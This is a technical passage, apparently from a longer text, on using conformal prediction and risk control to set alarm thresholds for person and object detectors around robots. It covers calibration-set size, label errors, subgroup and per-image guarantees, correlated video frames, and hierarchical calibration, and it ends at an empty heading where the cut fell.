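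In the COCO experiment described earlier, Andéol and colleagues tested the calibrated settings on another 2,500 images. In 1.9% of the test images, DETR, a transformer-based detector, kept fewer boxes than there were objects, which was within the 2% budget. To achieve this rate, it kept an average of 26.4 boxes per image. Under the milder box-count-recall loss, the average shortfall was 1.8% and the detector kept an average of 18.9 boxes. Neither percentage is a miss rate, since both losses only count boxes.

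With a 3% budget and the milder loss, DETR kept 14.4 boxes per image and YOLOv8 kept 10.1. YOLOv8's measured loss was 3.1%, slightly over budget. Andéol and colleagues attribute such small excesses to random sampling. This is consistent with the standard error, which can be as large as 0.34 percentage points for a 3% average over 2,500 independent test images.

YOLOv8's list was shorter, but its boxes had to be enlarged more. In the same experiments, with a 10% limit on objects not entirely inside their boxes, calibration stretched YOLOv8's boxes by a factor of 3.9 and DETR's by 1.3. A factor of 3.9 would turn a box that fits a worker half a metre wide into one about two metres wide, which could block an aisle as effectively as several surplus boxes.

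These figures are the best that Andéol and colleagues obtained for each loss across all the other settings. The guarantee can also be satisfied by very imprecise outputs. A notable share of the combinations they tried gave boxes as large as the image or dozens of possible classes per object. When they matched boxes to objects by a variant of the usual overlap measure, even the best combination stretched the boxes 29-fold and listed 47 classes for each.

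The images came from COCO's validation split, and Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that using it may break their own assumption. Developers often compare versions of a detector on that split, so the chosen version may do better on those images than on new ones. The experiment could not have revealed this problem, because the calibration and test images both came from that split. Any advantage would affect both sets equally, and the measured risk would still match the budget. The gap would appear only on images from elsewhere. A company that picks its detector by comparing candidates on the calibration images could have the same problem.

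### Counting objects that a box covers

Bao and colleagues checked where the boxes were. They ran YOLOv11n, another small detector, on COCO's validation images to find pedestrians, vehicles and traffic-related objects, excluding any object that took up less than 0.1% of the image. That left 3,205 images. An object counted as found if a single box of the right class covered at least 60% of it. This rule is more lenient than the usual overlap rule, because an oversized box passes and one large box can account for several people.

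They also reported what fixed thresholds would have done, which shows the price of each further object:

| Fixed threshold | Objects missed | Boxes kept per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 21.1% | 4.4 |
| 0.10 | 15.1% | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 11.2% | 10.3 |
| 0.02 | 8.0% | 18.1 |
| 0.01 | 6.5% | 27.1 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 added about 0.4 boxes per image for each percentage point it cut from the miss rate. Lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 added 6 boxes per image for each point. The fire experiment showed the same pattern, with false alarms instead of extra boxes.

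Bao and colleagues' calibrated version goes through the boxes in order of confidence and stops at the first one whose score is at or below a calibrated cut-off, which is almost the same as applying a threshold. With an allowed miss rate of 10%, it missed 10.0% of objects on average over 100 random splits of the data and kept 12.4 boxes per image. They kept all the objects of an image on the same side of each split but calibrated on individual objects, so the theorem does not strictly cover the procedure, although the measured miss rate matched the target.

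The number of boxes needed to stay within the 10% miss-rate budget depends on how much of an object a box must cover for the object to count as found. It was 10.4 per image when a box had to cover 50% of the object, and 18.0 when it had to cover 70%. A fixed threshold of 0.05 kept the same boxes in both cases, so its miss rate rose from 10.1% to 13.5%.

In a second version, Bao and colleagues adjusted the cut-off to each image. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict from the detector's scores how far down the list of boxes the cut-off needed to be. The miss rate was again 10.0%. The median number of boxes per image fell from 6.2 to 3.3, but the mean rose from 12.4 to 17.3 because a minority of images kept far more.

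They also tried a more conservative calibration, which bounds the largest error over every possible cut-off instead of the error at the one in use. It missed only 4.8% of objects, but it kept 82.8 boxes per image out of a permitted maximum of 100. Both methods met the 10% budget, but the conservative one kept nearly seven times as many boxes. A supplier who quotes only the guaranteed miss rate leaves out the number of boxes kept, which determines whether the machine is usable.

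None of these percentages is a miss rate for people. Bao and colleagues pooled pedestrians with vehicles and traffic objects and gave no separate figure for pedestrians. Given the smoke-only result, there is no reason to assume that each kind of object was missed 10% of the time.

### Mistakes in the labels

All of these miss rates compare the detector's output with human annotations, which contain mistakes. In one D-Fire image, the smoke that YOLOv8n "missed" was a white plume from a power station's cooling towers that had been labelled as smoke. Some of its false alarms were small spots near the horizon, and Sandireddy could not tell whether they were unlabelled distant smoke. Andéol and colleagues report that COCO annotators sometimes drew a box around a whole group as well as boxes around some of its members. They warn that calibration may need arbitrarily large corrections when labels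 are wrong and the detector does not make the same error.

Labeling errors matter most when the miss budget is strict. With 999 calibration images and a budget of 1%, the rank rule lets nine images fall below the threshold. Suppose five of the 999 show empty floors that someone marked as containing a person, and the detector correctly gives them very low scores. They take up five of the nine places, so the threshold has to drop until only four images with real people fall below it. The lower threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

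The opposite mistake, overlooking a person who is there, is more dangerous. If an annotator misses a worker crouching in the shadow of a pallet, the image is labelled as an empty floor and is not used to set the threshold. The people whom annotators overlook are probably also hard for the detector to find. The calibrated miss rate then describes only the people whom the annotators noticed, and adding more images labelled in the same way would not correct it.

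### Training the detector for its budget

Calibration only picks a point on the detector's trade-off between misses and false alarms, so reducing false alarms at a fixed limit on the miss rate requires a better detector or a better alarm score. Ordinary training does not optimize for this because it does not account for where calibration will set the threshold. In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) built the calibration step into training.

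They worked with the polyp task from the original paper on conformal risk control, where the threshold applies to pixels instead of boxes. Training proceeds in small batches of images. For each batch, the procedure does the following:

1. Split the batch at random into two parts.
2. Apply conformal risk control to the first part to find the threshold t that meets the miss budget with the model's current weights θ.
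3. On the second part, compute the false-positive rate F at that threshold. To make F change smoothly, each healthy pixel adds a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the gap between its score and t.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce F, taking into account that t will move as well.

The last step uses the chain rule:

dF/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂t) · (dt/dθ).

The first term lowers the scores of healthy pixels. The second term is new and requires the derivative of t, which is found by a search rather than a formula. The miss rate changes only when the threshold passes the score of a polyp pixel, so t equals the score of one polyp pixel in the first part of the batch, provided that no two scores are equal. The derivative dt/dθ is then the derivative of that pixel's score. A higher threshold means fewer false positives, so training pushes that score up.

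After training, the engineer calibrates the model on fresh images. The guarantee comes from this last calibration alone, so it holds even if the training went badly.

Yeh and colleagues started from PraNet, an existing polyp model, and tested miss-rate budgets of 1%, 5% and 10%, randomly dividing the images into calibration and test sets ten times for each budget. They compared the original model with a version given ordinary further training and a version given conformal risk training. All three kept the average miss rate at the budget. Without conformal risk training, the false-positive rate reached as much as 80% at the 1% budget, meaning the model marked most of the healthy tissue as polyp. Conformal risk training reduced false positives by 23–42% on average, depending on the budget.

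These rates count pixels, so they don't show how often a robot would stop. The idea should still carry over, because a calibrated alarm threshold is also the score of a single example, the k-th lowest-scoring image in the calibration set. Training could focus on raising the scores of images like that one, such as a worker half hidden by a shelf, rather than those of the thousands of easy images already far above the threshold. But with a 1% limit on the miss rate, a small batch would rarely contain the 99 images of people that the rank rule requires.

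## Which average does the bound describe?

If the calibration images and the images in use are exchangeable, the conformal bound holds, but it limits only the average miss rate. A detector that misses 1% on average may miss far more in one factory, in crowded images or among workers who crouch, and the average alone does not show how much more.

### One calibration set out of many

If a manufacturer installs 1,000 identical robot cells in identical surroundings and labels 999 new images of people for each, the rank rule with a 1% budget sets each cell's threshold at the tenth-lowest alarm score in its own calibration set. The thresholds differ because some sets happen to contain more hard images than others. The theorem bounds only the average miss rate over such sets, but a factory that buys one cell gets the miss rate of its own threshold, which may exceed 1%.

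Call this the cell's true miss rate: the share of all possible images with people that score below its threshold. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed how it varies from set to set. Consider the lowest-scoring 1.5% of all possible images with people. The true miss rate exceeds 1.5% only if the tenth-lowest calibration score lies above this group, which happens when at most nine of the 999 calibration images belong to it. If the images are i.i.d., the number that belong to it has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 999 tosses of a coin that lands heads 1.5% of the time. The chance of nine or fewer is about 7%. In general, for any rate E,

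P(true miss rate > E) = P(Bin(n, E) ≤ k − 1),

where Bin(n, E) is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability E. (The two sides are equal if scores never tie. With ties, the left side can only be smaller.)

Equivalently, the true miss rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For 999 images and k = 10 it is Beta(10, 990), which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. The true miss rate is above about 1.6% in 5% of calibration sets. It exceeds the 1% budget in 46% of them, so almost half of the manufacturer's cells would be over budget, most of them slightly.

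Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. In their example, the error budget is 10% and the true error rate is typically between 8% and 12%, so it exceeds the budget by at most about a fifth. With a 1% budget and the same number of images, the true rate can exceed the budget by more than half. The relative spread is roughly 1/√k, where k is the rank of the score that sets the threshold. Matching the precision of their example with a 1% budget therefore takes about 10,000 images with people.

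The Beta distribution applies only when every loss is either 0 or 1. Fractional losses have no such general formula, but experiments give an idea of the spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated their polyp model on 1,000 images with a 10% budget and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The fraction of polyp pixels missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Some of that spread comes from the test sets, which had only 781 images each.

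### Paying for confidence

A factory with one cell would rather have 95% confidence that its own true miss rate is at most 1%. The engineer can get this guarantee from the same sorted list of scores by choosing a smaller k. Vovk's formula gives the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1%, and the engineer takes the largest k for which this chance is at most 5%. With 999 images, the chance is 2.9% for k = 5 and 6.7% for k = 6, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest.

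The table compares the two promises for a budget of 1%.

| Images with people | k for a 1% average | Middle 90% of true miss rates | k for 95% confidence | Average miss rate with that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0.05% to 3.0% | none | – |
| 299 | 3 | 0.27% to 2.1% | 1 | 0.33% |
| 999 | 10 | 0.54% to 1.6% | 5 | 0.50% |
| 9,999 | 100 | 0.84% to 1.2% | 84 | 0.84% |

The smallest usable set rises from 99 images to 299. With 999 images, the average miss rate has to fall to half the budget, which requires a lower threshold and causes more false alarms. This effect shrinks as the calibration set grows, so labelling more images removes some of the extra false alarms. The 95% applies to the random draw of calibration images. One set in twenty may still produce a threshold that misses too many people, and the engineer can't tell from the calibration scores whether theirs is that one.

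Several methods give guarantees of this kind. Sandireddy mentions the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm of Xin Tong and colleagues, which also picks a low-ranked score so that the bound holds with high probability. For fractional losses, Stephen Bates and colleagues proposed risk-controlling prediction sets in 2021. Their method computes an upper confidence limit for the expected loss at every threshold, then lowers the threshold until the limit is below the budget there and at every lower threshold. Learn Then Test, mentioned earlier, instead tests the hypothesis that the expected loss is over budget at each candidate threshold. It computes a p-value for each threshold, corrects for multiple testing, and keeps the thresholds where it rejects the hypothesis. It can limit false alarms because it doesn't need the loss to fall steadily as the threshold falls.

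The choice of formula matters when the budget is small. Vovk also gives a simpler guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value. This guarantee adds a margin of √(−ln δ / 2n) to the budget, where n is the number of images and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 999 images and δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, almost four times the 1% budget. An engineer would need about 15,000 images to certify 1% at all with this formula, compared with 299 for the binomial formula.

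Unlike an ordinary acceptance test, conformal prediction uses the same images to choose the threshold and certify it. In the ordinary test, someone fixes the threshold in advance and counts the misses on fresh images. Vovk acknowledges that the two guarantees are very similar. If the detector misses at most four of 999 fresh images with people, the ordinary test also supports a true miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If it misses more, the test fails, and the engineer has to choose another threshold and collect new images.

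### Images or people

Suppose ten calibration images show people. Nine show one person each, and the detector finds all nine. The tenth shows nine people standing close together, and the detector finds none of them. The miss rate is 0% in nine images and 100% in the tenth, so the average miss rate per image is 10%. But the detector has missed nine of the 18 people, or 50%.

Conformal risk control (CRC) with the fraction loss bounds the average, over images, of the fraction of people missed in each image. Every image counts equally, however many people it shows, so a person in a group of nine counts for a ninth as much as a person alone. If the detector misses a larger fraction of people in crowded images, perhaps because people hide one another, the miss rate per person will be higher than the per-image average.

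The miss rate per image can also be higher than the rate per person. Suppose nine images show 11 people each, all of whom the detector finds, and a tenth shows one worker, whom it misses. The rate per person is then 1% and the rate per image is 10%. For a robot arm that stops when the detector finds anyone, the rate per image is the better guide.

Andéol and colleagues note that reweighting connects the two kinds of guarantee. One way to get a bound per person, without treating people in the same image as independent, uses the fact that CRC allows negative losses. If an image shows m people and the detector misses u of them, let its loss be u − αm. The expected loss is at most zero exactly when the expected number of missed people is at most α times the expected number of people. The engineer therefore runs CRC with a budget of zero. If no image can show more than M people, the largest possible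 loss is (1 − α)M, and the rule becomes

people missed in calibration ≤ α × (people in calibration) − (1 − α)M.

With 2,000 people in the 999 images, a 1% budget and at most M = 5 people per image, the right-hand side is 20 − 4.95 = 15.05, so the detector may miss 15 of the 2,000. As before, the machine must always stop at the lowest setting. A large M makes the rule strict, because the next image might contain M people and the detector might miss them all.

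### Empty floors

A camera over a robot cell records an empty floor most of the time. In an empty image, the fraction of people missed is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so any method that calibrates on all images has to assign it a value. In SeqCRC, Andéol and colleagues set the loss to zero. This choice hardly matters for everyday photographs if most of them contain an object, but on a factory floor it can make the guarantee almost worthless.

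Suppose 4% of the camera's images contain a person and the budget is 2%, as in one of the COCO experiments. With 2,500 calibration images, the losses may total at most 49.02. About 100 of the images show people, and the detector may miss everyone in 49 of them. The average over all images still meets the budget, because the 2,400 empty images each contribute a loss of zero.

If a share q of the images contain people, a bound of α on the average loss over all images allows an average loss of up to α/q on the images with people. For α = 2% and q = 4%, that is 50%. If only 40 of the 2,500 images showed people, their losses could total at most 40, so every threshold would satisfy the rule, even one so high that the detector reported nobody.

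The remedy is to calibrate only on images that contain people, as the rank rule does. Vovk proves more generally that if an engineer sorts examples into categories by a fixed rule and calibrates within one category, the probability of an error on a new example from that category is at most the budget. The rule may depend on the true label, so "contains a person" is an acceptable category even though nobody knows the label of a new image while the robot is running.

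The bound for images with people also does not depend on how often people appear. If more workers enter the cell but the images of them look the same as before, this bound still holds. A bound over all images would no longer hold, because a larger share of those images would have a positive loss.

Calibrating on occupied images takes more work. If 4% of images contain people, the engineer has to search about 25,000 randomly chosen images to find 999 occupied ones. A human annotator or an independent sensor has to identify them, because the detector would leave out the occupied images in which it finds nobody, and the calibration has to count those misses.

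If a detector misses 1% of the images with people and 4% of all images contain people, one supplier can report a miss rate of 1%, counting only images with people, and another can report 0.04%, counting all images. Both figures are right, but the second is low mostly because few images contain people.

### Workers who are hard to see

Even an average over images with people combines easy cases with hard ones. Someone walking upright across a bright floor is easier to find than someone crouching behind a pallet with only their back showing. If 5% of the images with people show crouching workers, a detector with an overall miss rate of 1% could miss 20% of those images and none of the others. If only 1% show crouching workers, it could miss all of them.

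Angelopoulos and Bates use a similar example to explain the limits of conformal guarantees. A method that is always right about group A, which makes up 90% of a population, and always wrong about group B, the other 10%, satisfies a 90% guarantee. Vovk imagines a 5% error rate that averages 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both men and women might object to calling 5% the probability of error. Sandireddy's smoke-only images show that such differences also occur in practice.

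The same problem arises with fractional losses. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, report that after ordinary CRC a polyp model misses most of the polyp in some images and almost none of it in others. The model gives each pixel a probability of being polyp, and they attribute the variation to using the same probability threshold for every image. Their method instead keeps the smallest set of pixels in each image that holds a certain share of the image's total probability, and it calibrates that share. In an image of a faint polyp, where every probability is low, it therefore keeps pixels that a fixed threshold would reject. In their experiments, the miss rates varied less from image to image.

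This approach works only if the scores add up to roughly the right total. When a detector returns no box for a half-hidden worker, that worker adds nothing to the total, so keeping 99% of it would still miss them. Luo and Zhou's theorem, like CRC's, applies only to the average over images.

An engineer can at least look for groups with high miss rates. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest dividing the test examples by some feature and reporting the result for the worst group. For a robot cell, annotators could record each person's posture, how much of the body is visible and how bright the scene is. Testing the rare groups takes many images, however. If the detector finds the worker in all of 50 test images of crouching workers, the binomial formula shows only that its miss rate for such images is below 5.8%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 such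 images with no misses.

### The image now in view

The guarantee limits to 1% the probability that the detector returns no box above the threshold when a person is present. The worker at the bench needs to know the probability that a person is present when the detector returns no such box and the arm keeps moving. That probability also depends on how often people are there, so it may not be 1%.

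Suppose a detector misses 1% of the images with people and raises false alarms on 9% of the empty ones, about the false-alarm rate of one fire detector at a 1% budget. If 4% of images contain people, 0.04% of all images are misses and 87.36% are empty images that correctly raise no alarm, so about one in 2,200 images without an alarm contains a person. If the cell is busy and 90% of images contain people, the miss rate is still 1%, but those shares become 0.9% and 9.1%, so 9% of the images without an alarm contain a person.

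The 1% describes the random draw of calibration sets and new images, so it also isn't the miss rate for any particular image. Detectors are normally deterministic, as Andéol and colleagues also assume, so the same image always produces the same boxes. By the time the robot has to decide, the calibration set and the image have already been drawn. With the threshold fixed, the detector will either always miss the worker in that image or never miss them.

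A stricter guarantee would require that, for each possible image, the error probability is at most 1% over the random choice of calibration set. Vovk proved that no useful method can offer this without assumptions about the distribution. In his setting a method returns a set of possible labels. For the robot cell these are "person" and "empty", and the arm moves only if the set does not include "person". The idea of the proof, applied to the cell, runs as follows:

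1. Choose an image of an empty floor on which the arm ought to keep moving. The camera will practically never record exactly the same pixels twice.
2. Imagine a second factory that is identical except within a tiny range of images around the chosen one. There, a worker is present whom the camera cannot tell from the floor, perhaps under a sheet of the same colour. Make the range so small that all 999 calibration images almost certainly fall outside it.
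3. The two factories then produce practically the same calibration sets, so the method treats the chosen image in the same way in both.
4. In the second factory, the guarantee requires the arm to stop on that image with a probability of at least 99%. The arm must therefore stop on it just as often in the first factory, where the floor is empty.

The argument works for almost any image, so the arm would have to stop at least 99% of the time whatever the camera showed. Vovk notes an exception for inputs that recur exactly, because a method could then calibrate on identical examples alone. The exception technically applies here because a digital camera can produce only a finite number of images, but at 640 × 480 pixels nobody could collect enough copies of each.

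The second factory sounds far-fetched, so an engineer might reasonably want to rule it out by assuming that images that look alike have similar labels. Guarantees for individual inputs are possible under strong enough assumptions. Vovk cites a method that achieves them when the data follow a linear model with normally distributed noise. But such a guarantee is no longer distribution-free, and a linear model describes the pixels of a factory camera poorly.

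In 2021, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues examined a weaker demand, that the error rate be at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude solution is to calibrate to an overall limit of α × δ. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most α. For a 1% limit in every group that makes up at least 5% of the images with people, the overall limit is 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 calibration images with people and a threshold low enough to cause many false alarms. Barber and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better than this crude solution for all such groups at once. Naming a few groups in advance, such as crouching or half-hidden workers, is more practical, because Vovk's result on categories allows a separate threshold for each group that the machine can recognise in use.

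## Are video frames from a factory exchangeable with the calibration frames?

So far, each calibration image has been a separate random draw, but a factory camera records video. If a worker in a dark jacket crouches by a pallet for ten seconds, a camera that takes 30 images a second records 300 frames of the same person in the same pose and light. If the detector misses the worker in one frame, it probably misses them in most of the others. The 300 frames resemble each other more than they resemble a new frame from another clip, so they are not exchangeable with the new frame. Whole clips may still be exchangeable with each other if nothing about the factory changes between calibration and use.

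### What 10,000 frames are worth

Suppose an engineer fixes a threshold and counts the misses in K clips of m frames each. Let ρ be the correlation between misses in two frames of the same clip. It is 0 if the misses are independent, and 1 if the detector always misses either every frame of a clip or none. Each frame then has m − 1 companions whose misses vary with its own, which multiplies the variance of the measured miss rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of frames by it gives the number of independent frames that would measure the miss rate equally well:

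effective number of frames = Km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 100 clips of 100 frames, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between frames in the same clip, the effective sample size is 10,000 / 50.5, or about 198. If the true miss rate is 1%, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.71 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for 10,000 independent frames.

Lengthening each of the 100 clips to 1,000 frames raises the effective number of frames only from 198 to just under 200, and it can never exceed K/ρ = 200. Labelling 1,000 clips of 10 frames takes the same 10,000 labels as 100 clips of 100 frames, but is equivalent to about 1,818 independent frames.

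The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and an engineer would have to estimate the real value from labelled clips. The effective number describes only the precision of a measured rate, so putting n = 198 into the rank rule would not give a valid threshold.

### Why a random split hides the problem

Suppose an engineer pools 20 clips of 500 frames, all showing people, and applies the rank rule with a 1% budget. The threshold is the 100th-lowest of the 10,000 alarm scores. Suppose also that frames from one clip score so alike that the score ranges of different clips never overlap. The 100 lowest scores then all come from the lowest-scoring clip. The detector misses every frame of a new clip if it scores lower than all 20, and otherwise misses none. If the clips are exchangeable, the new clip scores lowest with probability 1/21, so the average miss rate on a new clip is 4.8%, almost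 five times the budget.

The usual test would not reveal this. If the engineer shuffles the 10,000 frames and uses half for calibration and half for testing, each clip contributes about 250 frames to each half. The threshold is the 50th-lowest calibration score, which again falls within the lowest-scoring clip. About 50 of that clip's 250 test frames score below it, so the measured miss rate is about 50/5,000, or 1%, as promised. Shuffling makes the pooled frames exchangeable with each other, and nearly every test frame has a near-duplicate in the calibration half. Frames from a new clip have no near-duplicates there, so they are not exchangeable with the calibration frames.

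The same leak can occur between training and calibration. Calibration images have to be new to the detector, and a frame isn't new if the detector trained on neighbouring frames from the same clip.

The remedy is to put all frames from a clip in the same set, either calibration or test. With ten clips in each set, the measured miss rate in the example would average 1/11, or 9.1%. A single split could still be misleading, because in half of all splits the lowest-scoring clip is in the calibration set and the test set has no misses.

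### Counting clips instead of frames

Statisticians call such data hierarchical. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use the example of pupils sampled from several classrooms. They assume that the groups are exchangeable and that the observations within each group are too, but point out that this is not enough for ordinary split conformal prediction. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), gives every group the same total weight, however many observations it has.

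For a person detector, let F₁(t), …, F_K(t) be the fractions of frames missed in each of K clips at threshold t. HCP then chooses the highest threshold for which

(F₁(t) + … + F_K(t) + 1) / (K + 1) ≤ α.

This rule is conformal risk control applied to clips instead of images. The probability of missing a frame picked at random from a new clip is at most α, and at least α − 2/(K + 1) if scores from different clips never tie.

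This rule is much stricter than pooling the frames. With 100 clips of 100 frames and a 1% budget, the clips' miss fractions may total 0.01 × 101 − 1 = 0.01, so the detector may miss one of the 10,000 frames. The pooled rank rule would let it miss 99. A 1% budget now requires at least 99 clips rather than 99 frames, so twenty clips are too few, however long they are.

HCP builds on four earlier methods by Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*:

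- Subsampling once picks one observation at random from each group and applies the ordinary conformal rule to those.
- Repeated subsampling does this many times and averages the resulting p-values.
- Pooling averages the groups' score distributions and reads the cut-off from that average, without the extra 1 that stands for the new group.
- Double conformal spends half the error budget within groups and half across them. It needs groups of equal size.

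Lee and colleagues compared HCP with three of these in a simulation where prediction intervals were allowed to miss the true value 20% of the time.

| Method | Proven limit on the error rate | Error rate, 10 calibration groups of 2 | Error rate, 50 calibration groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | α | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Subsampling once | α | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| Pooling | α + (1 − α)/(K + 1) | 23.4% | 20.5% |
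| Double conformal | α | 10.6% | 3.7% |

Subsampling once comes close to the target on average, but the result depends heavily on which observations are picked. Dunn and colleagues applied it 1,000 times to the same simulated data, and the upper end of a 90% interval ranged from 1.6 to 3.6. With repeated subsampling, it stayed between 2.4 and 2.7. They proved only that repeated subsampling keeps the error rate below 2α. Lee and colleagues later proved a limit of α by also assuming that group sizes are exchangeable.

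The frames of a clip are not exchangeable with each other, because a person who walks in is at the edge of the picture first and in the middle later. An engineer can make them exchangeable by shuffling the frames within each clip, but the bound then covers a frame picked at random from a new clip, not the first frame. For example, a detector that missed only the first frame of every 100-frame clip would have a miss rate of 1%.

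### Clip, shift or site?

The group can be a clip, an episode (one person's visit to the monitored zone, from arrival to departure), a whole shift, a camera or a site. The right choice depends on what will be new when the robot is in use. Dunn and colleagues distinguish between predicting an observation from a new group and predicting another observation from a group already in the data. For the second task, they show that data from that group alone are enough.

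If a robot cell stays where the engineer calibrated it, its site is already in the data, but each new episode is not. Episodes are a reasonable unit if they are unrelated. If one worker runs the cell for a whole shift, every episode in that shift shows the same person in the same clothes, and the shift is the safer unit. A 1% budget then requires at least 99 shifts, or about 50 days of recording at two shifts a day. Two cameras that watch the same cell record the same episodes, so their frames belong in the same groups.

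A supplier who wants to promise a miss rate for the next customer's factory needs to treat each site as a group. With data from one site, K = 1 and the left-hand side of the HCP rule is at least 1/2, so the rule can't guarantee a miss rate below 50%, even with a million frames. Suppose the detector works perfectly in half of all factories and finds nobody in the other half. A supplier who calibrates in a good factory sees no misses and gets a correct guarantee for that factory, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the next one, where the detector may miss everyone. A 1% bound for a new site requires at least 99 calibration sites.

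The supplier can use fewer sites by setting separate error limits for images and for sites. Suppose they label the same number of images at each of 19 sites, find the highest threshold that keeps each site's measured miss rate at or below 1%, and use the lowest of the 19 thresholds. By the rank argument, the probability that a new site would need an even lower threshold is at most 1/20, so an equally large sample from that site has at least a 95% chance of having a miss rate of 1% or less. The method sets no limit on the miss rate in the remaining 5% of cases.

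### One example from each scene

Luo and colleagues, whose warning systems for robots came up earlier, avoid dependent calibration data by taking one example from each scene. Their driver-warning system predicts where nearby road users will go and computes a safety score from the prediction, such as the distance to the nearest car. A situation is unsafe if the true score, which is known only afterwards, turns out to be below a set limit. To miss at most a share ε* of unsafe situations, the system works as follows:

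1. Collect n past situations that turned out to be unsafe, and compute the predicted safety score of each.
2. Count how many of these scores are lower than the predicted score of the new situation, breaking ties at random. Add 1 and divide by n + 1 to get a rank q.
3. Set ε = ε* − 1/(n + 1), and warn the driver if q is at most 1 − ε.

With 29 unsafe examples and a 5% limit, ε is 1/60, and the system warns unless the new situation scores as safer than all 29. An unsafe situation does so with probability 1/30. This is the rank rule reversed, because here a high score means safety.

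Luo and colleagues also prove that any warning system based only on such ranks has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε*. With n = 29 examples and a limit of ε* = 1%, this lower bound is 70%. They report that their method needs on the order of 1/ε* examples, compared with 1/ε*² for a standard learning-theory guarantee, but the latter figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With the binomial formula, 95% confidence takes only about three times as many examples as the conformal minimum.

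Their assumption, which they call marginal exchangeability, is the limited form described earlier, in which each new example only has to be exchangeable with the calibration examples on its own. For a robot cell, this would mean calibrating on one randomly chosen frame from each of, say, 999 episodes. If a new episode has 100 frames, a frame picked at random from it has a miss probability of at most 1%. Suppose the probability is exactly 1% for every frame. The guarantee then holds whether the misses are independent or perfectly correlated. If they were independent, 63% of episodes would contain at least one miss, but practically none would have misses in every frame. If they were perfectly correlated, 99% of episodes would contain no misses and the other 1% would have misses in every frame.

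Luo and colleagues acknowledge such correlation but argue that it matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, and more to a company with a large fleet, which could have several failures at once. It also matters more to a worker beside a robot than to the single driver, because the worker's safety during even a single visit to the cell depends on hundreds of related frames.

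The driving system was tested on two public datasets. nuScenes has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and the Lyft dataset has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each. One trajectory was taken at random from each scene, and the trajectories were then shuffled into calibration and test sets 100 times. With only 50 to 70 unsafe calibration examples, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound. The false-alarm rate on nuScenes was generally well below 1%.

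They also tested a system that warns when a robot gripper is about to fail to pick up an object. With a 5% limit on the miss rate, it missed 5% of failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With a 10% limit, the figures were 10% and 4%. When they replaced the predicted scores with random numbers, the miss rate still met the limit, but the false-alarm rate was between 90% and 95%.

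Luo and colleagues then checked whether failures cluster by measuring how much the miss rate varied across the 100 splits. On the Lyft data, the variance was between 0.00096 and 0.0024 for limits from 2% to 10%. They conclude that users need not worry much about highly correlated failures, provided that the test samples are not themselves highly correlated. But these variances correspond to standard deviations of 3 to 5 percentage points, which is not small next to a 2% limit. The check also can't detect clustering within a scene, because each trajectory came from a different scene. Testing for that would require several snippets from each scene. For a robot cell, it would require labelling whole episodes and counting the misses in each.

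### A whole room as one example

A mobile robot poses a further problem, because the detector's earlier output affects where the robot goes and therefore what its camera sees. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) studies a four-legged robot that crosses a room while a detector draws three-dimensional boxes around the chairs. Calibration enlarges the boxes, which changes the robot's route and gives the detector views that may be rare in the calibration data.

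They therefore treated each room as a single calibration example. In each of 400 simulated rooms with one to five chairs, they found the smallest margin at which the enlarged boxes covered every visible chair from all of 2,000 possible robot positions. They then ranked the 400 margins and chose one that, with 99% confidence, would be too small in at most 15% of new rooms. This margin was 0.75 m on each side of a box. Because it allows for the worst position, the bound holds for any route through those positions.

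They also calibrated a margin on the average over rooms and positions, which came to only 0.05 m. In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot with this margin mistook part of a chair for free space at some point in 54% of the rooms and hit a chair in 14%. With the room-based margin, neither happened. When they changed the route planner to put more weight on the remaining distance to the goal, the share of rooms with such a mistake rose to 64% for the averaged margin and 2% for the room-based one. The averaged bound applies to a random position in a random room, but a robot passes through many positions in each room, and one bad view can cause a mistake. Similarly, a worker's safety can depend on a whole episode, in which case a bound for a random frame gives less protection than it appears to.

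Dixit and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. With the 0.73 m margin calculated from the simulated rooms, the robot was safe in 90% of the trials. With the averaged margin, it hit a chair in half of them. Three failures in 30 trials are consistent with the 15% limit but don't confirm it, since by the binomial formula the true failure rate could be as high as about 24%. The real rooms were also not a random sample from the simulated ones, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still, whereas people move.

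Treating each whole room as one example leaves few examples for calibration. In another simulated test, the researchers used some of the 400 rooms to train the detector further and the rest to calibrate it. With 200 rooms for each, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of the test rooms. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76%.

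### One continuous recording

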